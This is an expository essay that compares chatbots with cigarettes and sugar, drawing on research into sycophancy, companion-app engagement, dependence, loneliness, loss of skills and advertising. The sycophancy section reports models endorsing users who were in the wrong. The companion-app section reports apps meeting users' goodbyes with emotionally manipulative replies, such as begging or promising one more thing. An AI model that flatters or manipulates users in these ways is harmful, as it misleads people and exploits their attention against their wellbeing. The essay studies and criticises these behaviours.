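In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.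 OpenAI also added reminders during long sessions to take a break.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman raised the alert to "code red", the most urgent of the company's three levels, and asked for a faster, more reliable and more personalised chatbot, Quartz reported.

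A company can get 5% more daily users by attracting new people or by getting those who come twice a week to come every day. The 5% target did not cover conversation length, and faster answers might even shorten conversations. But the target still gave staff a reason to worry about safety improvements that made the product less appealing, much as food companies worry about healthier recipes.

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks returning users because their return is a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People do often go back to things that help them, but HH also had a higher return rate, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A better test of usefulness would be to ask people some months later whether they were glad of the time they had spent. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight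 to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, which is probably too low, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users by then. GPT-5.2, then the newest model, had additional guardrails to discourage the kind of relationships some people had formed with GPT-4o. But users had been able to choose a "friendly" personality for ChatGPT since November 2025. OpenAI has released several models since, and the test results for GPT-5 may not apply to them.

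### Whether people return to a model that flatters them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had decided that they had. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The problem was not confined to OpenAI, and it was older than HH, since the version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024.

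They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and saw an AI reply that either took the writer's side or said the writer was wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to either approve or disapprove of their conduct. In both experiments, people who got approval rated the answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

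Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the research in *Science* with three experiments, 2,405 participants and similar results. According to The Decoder, neither giving the model a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a difference. A label on the product is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

The 13% figure has two weaknesses. It measures whether people said they would return, and nobody checked whether they did. The comparison model was also instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People might have been much more willing to return to a balanced adviser.

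OpenAI's test of the model version HH measured whether people actually came back. But HH differed from the other versions in more than flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Flattery probably brings people back, but neither study shows by how much.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. Their argument seems right for personal advice to consumers, who may never learn that the advice was bad. It seems less convincing for workplace tools, because an employer who pays for a code checker wants to know about mistakes in the code.

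### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps are built around the user's relationship with a character. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes human-like avatars, personalities that customers can adjust, and characters that adapt to each user's preferences. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to earlier research cited in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety.

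People often say goodbye to an AI companion before they close the app, which gives it a chance to reply with something that keeps them there. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations. They also tested how six popular apps reply. GPT-4o played the user 200 times on each app, chatting for four rounds and then saying goodbye. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

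PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to users' goodbyes in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for its users' well-being, gave no manipulative replies.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion they had built. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same five manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that behaved this way.

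| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment wasn't the reason. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the reply that promised one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five. Many people were being polite. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen,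 so the effect didn't depend on a long attachment.

At the 5-cent hourly margin from the earlier advertising example, 82 more seconds earn a company only about a tenth of a cent. A company that makes its companion beg or threaten would probably lose more from cancellations than it gained from the extra time. The promise of one more thing held people longest and didn't make them more likely to say they would quit, so a company that chose its farewells by A/B test would probably end up with that one.

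De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the apps' behaviour reflects their makers' aims. Their test shows what the apps said, but not why. Customers write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model playing a jealous lover may plead with a user not to leave without being told to by the company. Still, Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid such replies if it wants to.

### How the five features apply to chatbots

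The closest thing a chatbot has to a dose is the amount of warmth and approval in its answers. OpenAI can adjust this through the weights in training, and people seem to like a certain level best. Users preferred HH in a small test, but after its release the most vocal of them found its warmth and approval excessive, much as people can find a drink too sweet. Warmth is more like sugar than nicotine, since some of it is good for people and the best amount depends on the person and the subject.

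The speed of the reward is a weaker parallel. Faster answers and faster nicotine delivery both reward people sooner, but only the faster answers save them time, because they can finish and leave. A closer parallel is between food whose flavour is designed to fade so that people take another bite and companion chatbots that add one more message to keep a conversation going.

Companion apps add sensory appeal with avatars, and ChatGPT does so with a voice that sighs and pauses. Early testers of the voice told it "I'll miss you". But when OpenAI and MIT studied users' well-being, they found that voice made no difference. Personality may matter more than sound, judging by the people who asked for GPT-4o back.

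Chatbots most resemble sugar and tobacco in how available they are. People can use a chatbot on their phones at any hour, often for free, and don't have to go out for more as a smoker does when a pack runs out. The main obstacle to constant use is usage limits, which companies set to save money. Constant availability is a problem only when people already find a product hard to stop using.

GPT-5 does not fit the last feature, a reformulation that only looks healthier. Outside testers found real improvements in it, and some users disliked it for being less agreeable, whereas "light" cigarettes kept their smokers without reducing the harm. The return to GG fits better. OpenAI told the public that GG had "more balanced behavior", which was true compared with HH, but GG was still sycophantic. Altman had said so himself, while no tobacco executive made a similar admission when launching a filter.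 Break reminders could turn out to be like filters if people dismiss them.

### Software that can change overnight

A chatbot can adapt to each user's circumstances, such as the end of a marriage, while a brand of cigarettes or a flavour of crisps is the same for everyone who buys it. ChatGPT can refer to a user's earlier conversations and stored facts about them, and can mirror their tone, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

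Chatbots also change much faster than cigarettes or food. OpenAI released HH over two days to a service with 500 million weekly users, far too quickly for outside researchers to test it before most users had it. They can't test it now either, because only OpenAI can run it, whereas a chemist can still analyse a cigarette from 1975.

The same speed makes repairs easier. OpenAI reduced the flattery in HH with a few lines of instructions on a Sunday night and replaced the model by Tuesday, while a tobacco company that wanted a less addictive cigarette would have to change its crops and factories. Making a chatbot less compelling therefore takes little engineering work, and the main drawback for the company is losing users. The backlash over the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was the largest OpenAI had faced from users, according to Platformer, and two months later the company set the target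 of 5% more daily users.

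## Dependence, harm and benefit

Judging whether chatbots resemble cigarettes and sugar requires evidence on how many people lose control of their use, how that harms them and what they gain, in addition to usage figures.

### Losing control of cigarettes, food and social media

About 69% of people who try a cigarette go on to smoke every day, at least for a time. Birge, Duffy and colleagues (2018) calculated this from eight surveys in *What Proportion of People Who Try One Cigarette Become Daily Smokers?* Daily smoking isn't quite the same as dependence, which Anthony, Warner and Kessler measured in a US survey from the early 1990s. They found that 32% of people who had ever used tobacco had at some point met the clinical criteria for dependence on it, compared with 23% for heroin and 15% for alcohol.

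A dependent smoker who stops usually becomes irritable, anxious and restless within a day, sleeps badly and has trouble concentrating. These withdrawal symptoms are worst in the first few days and mostly fade within a month, but many people start smoking again before then. In 2022, according to the CDC, about two-thirds of US adult smokers wanted to quit and half tried, but fewer than one in ten succeeded.

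Researchers disagree about whether sugar or ultra-processed food is addictive, and no diagnostic manual lists such an addiction. Ashley Gearhardt, who compared the design of cigarettes and food, also created the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that applies the criteria for drug addiction, such as trying and failing to cut down, to eating. In a 2023 article in the *BMJ*, she and her colleagues estimated that 14% of adults and 12% of children meet its threshold for food addiction.

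Sceptics reply that people with an eating disorder also score highly on the questionnaire, so a high score doesn't show that the food itself is addictive. *Sugar Addiction: The State of the Science* (Westwater, Fletcher and Ziauddeen, 2016) found that rats behave like addicts towards sugar only when experimenters restrict their access to it, and found little evidence of sugar addiction in people. In 2025, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health scanned the brains of 50 adults after they drank an ultra-processed milkshake. Dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, did not rise significantly on average, though responses varied widely.

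But people can overeat without being addicted. In an earlier NIH trial, led by Kevin Hall, 20 adults spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on a minimally processed one, eating as much as they liked. On the ultra-processed diet they ate about 500 more calories a day and gained 0.9 kilograms. Similarly, critics of chatbots don't have to prove addiction to show overuse.

Economists have measured overuse of social media without relying on a diagnosis. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recorded the screen time of about 2,000 American smartphone users for *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid a randomly chosen group to spend less time for three weeks on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, and still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly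 habit. Another random group could set their own daily limits and used the apps 16% less. They had always been free to cut down without the limits, so this suggests that they had wanted to use the apps less than they did.

From these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps, that would be about 46 minutes. The figure measures an internality, because people would not spend this time on the apps if they could stick to their own plans. It doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicted.

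### The OpenAI and MIT studies

The best-known trial of chatbots and well-being is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which means compulsive use with bad consequences.

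People who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The link was strongest for emotional dependence. Most scores were low, however, and emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than those who chose their own topics. People who used voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than people who typed, but this advantage disappeared with longer daily use.

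The trial provides little evidence about very heavy users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, less than a third of the 93 minutes reported for Character.AI users. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in loneliness over the four weeks could be due to the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

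A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at existing ChatGPT users. It used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotion in more than 3 million conversations, so that no person had to read them. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The study also included a survey with 4,076 replies, 1,743 from unusually heavy users of voice mode and the rest from a random sample of voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the website, so it missed people who used only the phone app and anyone who closed the pop-up.

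### How many ChatGPT users show signs of trouble

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a typical week, about 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Of a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people and 0.07% would be 700,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the attachment figure as evidence that some users have developed, or may develop, pathological emotional dependence on chatbots.

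OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates a lot. Suppose that 0.15% of users are too attached, and that a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. About 40% of the people it flags would not be too attached. A classifier that missed many cases would instead make the estimate too low. Outside researchers can't easily check which has happened, because OpenAI holds the conversations.

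The estimates for psychosis and suicide also count people who were in distress while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. In a 2023 US government survey, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the previous year, so any service with a billion users will have many suicidal users. The figures are still useful because they show how many people a bad answer could reach.

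### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

Heavy users of chatbots could be lonelier for several reasons. Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, or time with a chatbot may replace time with friends. Something else, such as losing a job, may make a person lonelier and give them more time to chat. A survey could therefore find that heavy users were lonelier even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

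All of these explanations fit the OpenAI and MIT trial, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but let people decide how long to talk. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't solve the problem, because a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and also start talking to ChatGPT every night.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the first survey tended to remain heavy users, and people with high use at the second survey had lower well-being. The researchers attributed this mainly to spending less time with other people in person, but they measured all three in the second survey, so they couldn't tell which had changed first. The links were also weak, and nearly two-thirds of the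 original users did not answer the second survey.

In one of their less prominent results, 108 of the 439 people who answered again had stopped using Character.AI, about a quarter in a year. Fewer than one in ten smokers quit in a year, although most want to. Many of the Character.AI users had probably never wanted to stop and just lost interest, which rarely happens with smokers, and some may have moved to another chatbot.

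### Experiments that change people's use

Researchers can separate cause from effect by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. About half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services and checked whether people used ChatGPT anyway.

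The people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. They also met more people face to face. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment, when they could use AI again, they were still less lonely than the comparison group. However, their mood and general well-being did not improve.

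This is fairly good evidence that even practical use of ChatGPT can slightly increase loneliness. But the participants knew they were giving up AI and may have made an effort to see people. About 26% of the comparison group dropped out, against 14% of the group that gave up AI for two weeks, which could also have affected the result. The effect didn't depend on how long people normally used AI each day, so the trial doesn't support a simple rule that harm increases with time spent.

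The trial also shows that some people can readily stop. Of the 306 people asked to give up AI for two weeks, at least 214, or 70%, did so completely. The researchers offered them an $80 bonus for succeeding and had admitted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which excluded anyone too dependent to accept that offer. Even so, they did better than smokers who try to quit without help, most of whom relapse within about a week.

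Two other trials varied how the chatbot behaved. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,364 participants. Some discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and others used no chatbot. Those with the agreeable chatbot spent just as much time with other people but enjoyed it slightly less, rating their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. This was apparently because the agreeable chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as other people did.

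In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal calculations to make five versions of it, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and friendly. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants found the warmer versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points. Over the same weeks, participants became sadder when conversations ended.

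Using the warmer versions for a month had no measurable effect on people's mental health or social lives. People who had talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who had talked about politics, but no worse than people who had used the chatbot only once. The researchers therefore suggest that these talks may have replaced something better rather than done direct harm.

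In some trials, chatbot companionship had no overall effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the two groups did not differ in loneliness or in their relationships. All these trials lasted a month or less, and the participants were mostly ordinary adults. The results suggest that chatbots have a small average effect on social life, but they could still seriously harm a few people.

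### Whether to call it addiction

Some chatbot users describe their own use as addictive. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 such accounts on Reddit. In 125, the person was absorbed in role-playing fictional stories, in 86 they had become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in 13 they could not stop asking it questions. The other accounts did not fit a type or gave too little detail.

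Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described a chatbot dominating the person's thoughts and 32% described conflict with work, study or other parts of life. About 23% reported failed attempts to cut down and 19% reported withdrawal. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and said that only chatting relieved their stress. *Accros à ChatGPT ou Claude, ils rejoignent des groupes de parole* (Golberg, 2026) reports from France that some people who can't stop using chatbots now join online meetings modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous.

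Critics of the word "addiction" say researchers have not agreed on criteria for diagnosing it. Researchers have adapted most of their questionnaires from older ones about the internet or gaming. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots, which concluded that none had shown a distinct behavioural addiction.

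People who call themselves dependent may also mean something milder than a psychiatrist would. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI with those who did not. Both groups typically gave the lowest answer on the scale when asked whether they found their use hard to control or whether it had damaged their relationships.

Sampling is another difficulty. Shen and colleagues searched Reddit for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so they were bound to find people who felt addicted. Their study describes what such people experience but can't show how common those experiences are. Nobody checked the posts against medical records either.

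People often use AI heavily because it is useful. A programmer may open a chatbot 50 times a day for the same reason that a translator opens a dictionary. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed 114 US adults for a year and found that only seven (6.1%) had an average score above the midpoint on a scale of problematic use. People who had turned to AI for social reasons or to escape their problems had higher scores a year later. Using AI to manage their feelings accounted for more than half of this link, while how often they used it accounted for about a fifth.

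The 6.1% may be too low. Participants who dropped out were more impulsive and more likely to have a mental-health condition than those who stayed. The researchers also removed two questions from the original scale because they overlapped with others in the survey. Those questions were about feeling anxious without the chatbot and failing to cut down, which are two of the clearest signs of addiction.

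Defenders of the word "addiction" can reply that a lack of agreed criteria is normal for a new product, since psychiatrists needed years to agree on earlier behavioural addictions. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) reports that both main diagnostic manuals now list gambling disorder, but only one fully recognises gaming disorder, while the other lists it as needing further study. Reddit posts can show that a problem exists even though the people who write them aren't representative. And a minority can lose control of a product that most people use sensibly, as happens with alcohol.

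In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Drug addiction is similar in that people often keep wanting a drug after they have stopped enjoying it much. For every 23 people who used a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The resemblance is incomplete, because the warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one, whereas a larger dose of a drug usually makes dependence more likely. People could also show the pattern without being harmed or finding themselves unable to stop.

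On this evidence, some people are dependent on chatbots. A few of those who describe their use on Reddit would probably meet the diagnostic manual's criteria for gambling addiction if the criteria referred to chatbots instead of gambling. The evidence doesn't yet show how many people are dependent.

The available percentages mostly measure different things:

| Product | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
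| Cigarettes | 69% | People who try one and at some time become daily smokers |
| Tobacco | 32% | People who have ever used it and at some time met clinical criteria for dependence |
| Ultra-processed food | 14% | Adults above the threshold of a questionnaire, with no official diagnosis behind it |
| Internet | 6–7% | People worldwide with problematic use, according to Eken and colleagues |
| Chatbots | 23% | Trial participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less |
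| Chatbots | 6.1% | 114 US adults with an average score above the midpoint of a questionnaire |
| ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users whose messages in one week suggested heightened attachment |

The 32% figure for tobacco and the 0.15% figure for ChatGPT measure different things, so their ratio does not show that tobacco is about 200 times as addictive as ChatGPT. The tobacco figure covers a lifetime and is based on interviews about clinical criteria, while the ChatGPT figure covers a single week and is based on software that reads messages. If different people became too attached each week, the share affected over several years could be many times higher than 0.15%.

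### Deaths and mental-health crises

Tobacco causes about 7.2 million deaths a year by the estimate given earlier, and up to half of people who never stop smoking die from it. Lara-Castor and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, attributed about 340,000 deaths and 2.2 million new cases of type 2 diabetes a year to sugary drinks. Researchers calculate such totals by combining surveys of how much people consume with estimates of how much that consumption raises the risk of disease. They can't do the same for chatbots, because nobody knows how much a given amount of use raises the risk of death.

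By November 2025 The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had a mental-health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a more recent paper that links extensive chatbot use to psychological harm and suicide. These counts leave out cases that reporters and lawyers didn't find, but they may also include people who would have had a crisis without a chatbot.

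A rough calculation can still rule out the possibility that chatbots are as deadly as tobacco. About 1.2 billion people use tobacco, and it causes 7.2 million deaths a year, or around six for every thousand users. At that rate, a billion chatbot users would mean six million extra deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths in the world, and statisticians would have noticed. Much smaller effects could easily go undetected. More than 700,000 people a year die by suicide, and if chatbots raised that number by 1%, the extra 7,000 deaths would be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

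Chatbots have been a mass product for only four years. Cigarettes would have looked fairly safe after four years, because lung cancer takes decades to develop. Chatbots are unlikely to cause anything like cancer, but the effect on a child who grows up confiding mainly in a chatbot might also take many years to appear.

Chatbots also have some beneficial effects. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from having suicidal thoughts. People can be wrong about what helped them, but a fair estimate of deaths from chatbots would have to subtract any they prevent, while tobacco has no comparable benefit.

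### Loss of skills

People who let a chatbot do their work may get worse at doing it themselves, a harm with no close equivalent in cigarettes or sugary drinks. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI developers and safety researchers have neglected this harm. They searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on threats to thinking or mental health, none about loss of skills.

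In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower than them in a later exam, which they took without AI. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did even better in practice and about as well as the students without AI in the exam.

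Experienced professionals may lose skills too. After four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that helps doctors find growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before. The system wasn't a chatbot, and because the researchers didn't assign it at random, other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. Suh and colleagues mention a year-long study of cancer specialists in which better results with AI hid a gradual loss of expertise.

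How much it matters that people lose a skill by relying on a tool depends on whether they will need the skill without it. Few adults suffer because calculators have made them slower at long division. A student who can't do algebra is worse off, because later mathematics builds on it. Students can often regain the skill by practising, whereas a smoker with lung cancer usually can't recover by quitting.

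### What users get in return

Smokers get pleasure, some alertness and relief from stress, but much of that stress is withdrawal from the previous cigarette. In a 2014 *BMJ* article that combined 26 studies, people who quit became less anxious, depressed and stressed than people who kept smoking. Sugary drinks taste good and supply energy, and many contain caffeine, although someone who is only thirsty could drink water.

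The measured benefits of chatbots are larger and more varied. In an experiment with 453 professionals, Noy and Zhang (2023) found that those who used ChatGPT for writing tasks finished 40% faster and produced work that evaluators rated 18% higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems the agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about twice as much for the least experienced. Both studies used much weaker models than today's. Workers may not keep all of this gain, because employers can respond to faster work by assigning more.

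A chatbot can also improve learning when teachers design it for that purpose. Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The Turkish students learned less when they used a chatbot that simply gave them the answers.

The evidence on health information is more mixed. In an Oxford trial, 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what was wrong and what to do. When the researchers gave chatbots the full descriptions, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots identified one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people using their normal methods, such as a search engine. The chatbot users often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. The trial used models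 from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

Many people also want emotional help from AI. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, conversation or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for help with their mental health, rising to almost half of users in severe distress. These figures are evidence of demand, but they don't measure whether users benefited.

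A chatbot built for therapy can probably help. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average in those who used one called Therabot. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the improvement may have come from getting any attention at all. Clinicians also monitored the conversations, and general assistants don't have such supervision.

Companion apps seem to relieve loneliness mainly in the short term. De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person. The longer trials described above found no lasting benefit. These results are compatible, since a chatbot can cheer someone up for an evening without helping them make friends. Companion apps resemble cigarettes in offering quick relief without lasting improvement, although cigarettes cause most of the discomfort they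 relieve.

### How a useful product can be overused

A chatbot can be good for someone overall even if they use it too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman spends 20 minutes one evening getting a chatbot's help with a tax form, and the help is worth $10 to her. She then chats for another 40 minutes. The enjoyment is worth $2 to her, but she goes to bed late, and the lost sleep does her $5 worth of harm the next day. She is $7 better off than without the chatbot, but would have been $10 better off if she had stopped after the tax form.

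She would have stopped if she had expected the lost sleep to cost her $5, but kept going if it seemed at the time to cost only $1. The $4 she didn't count is the internality. Adding up her benefits for the evening wouldn't reveal the problem, because the total is still positive. Asking whether she wants to keep her chatbot wouldn't reveal it either, because she sensibly does. Most smokers have an internality too, but their total is negative, so they would do better to quit.

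Some of the experiments suggest that chatbot users misjudge the costs in this way. The Turkish students who had the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They mostly chose it because it was easy to talk to and they felt understood, not because its advice was better. In the three-week trial, the same kind of agreeable chatbot left people less satisfied with their real social contacts.

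It is harder to estimate what share of all chatbot use people would give up if they judged its downsides correctly. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had given up AI for two weeks said they used it less afterwards, much as the paid group did in the social media experiment. But the ChatGPT records some of them shared showed no significant difference from the comparison group. The trial also didn't let people set their own limits, so it can't provide a figure to compare with the 31% for social media. That figure is a poor guide to chatbots, since people use chatbots for work much more than they use Instagram for work. The share of use people would give up is probably lower for practical tasks and higher for companion apps.

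## How the products are advertised to new users

Tobacco and food companies spent heavily on advertising to win customers, whose habitual purchases later paid for it. AI companies now advertise too, but they have gained most of their users by offering the product for free and building it into software people already had.

### How cigarettes and sugar found customers

Until the mid-1950s Philip Morris sold Marlboro to women as a mild cigarette. It then switched to advertisements with cowboys, which presented an image of independence and said little about tobacco. By the early 1970s Marlboro was the world's best-selling cigarette. Other campaigns addressed health worries. In 1946 R.J. Reynolds started telling Americans that more doctors smoked Camels than any other cigarette. Around 1970 the American sugar industry advised people who were trying to eat less to have a sweet snack shortly before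 lunch.

The sugar and tobacco industries both gave away samples. By 1913, about one American in nine had drunk a free Coca-Cola, by the company's estimate. Cigarette companies gave away 11.1 billion cigarettes in 2002, including some through "buy three packs, get one free" offers, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023). Federal rules ended most free cigarette samples in 2010, and in 2022 the companies gave away 28,000 cigarettes.

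The largest cigarette companies spent $8.01 billion on advertising and promotion in the United States in 2022, or about 92 cents for every pack they sold. About 86% of that paid for price discounts, which matter most to people with little money, including the young. Another $825 million went to shops and wholesalers as promotional allowances, which include payments for shelf space and display. The rest, from magazine advertisements to coupons, came to about $300 million. The Rudd Center, a food-policy research group, counted just over $1 billion of US advertising for sugary and energy drinks in 2018.

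Children are valuable customers because they have decades of buying ahead of them, and most adult smokers started before they were 18. Reynolds, which had sold Hawaiian Punch with a cartoon character, introduced another cartoon mascot, Joe Camel, to American smokers in the late 1980s. In a 1991 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, 91% of six-year-olds matched Joe Camel with a picture of a cigarette, about as many as recognised the Disney Channel's logo. Reynolds denied aiming the character at children and dropped it in 1997.

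### Whether advertising raised consumption

Cigarette companies long argued that advertising only persuades smokers to change brands. If they were right, the advertising did little harm to public health, since a smoker who switches from Camel to Marlboro smokes as much as before.

Researchers can test the equivalent claim about food by randomly assigning the advertisements children see. Harris, Bargh and Brownell (2009) found that children who watched a cartoon with food advertisements ate 45% more crackers than children who watched it with other advertisements. The crackers weren't advertised, so the children were not just switching brands. In an Australian trial with 160 children at holiday camps, Norman and colleagues (2018) found that those who saw food advertisements both on television and in an online game ate more at snack time and didn't make up for it at lunch, a difference of about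 46 calories a day.

Nobody can ethically run such a trial with cigarettes, so the evidence on smoking comes mostly from countries that banned advertising. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, estimated that a comprehensive set of bans cuts tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a limited set has little or no effect.

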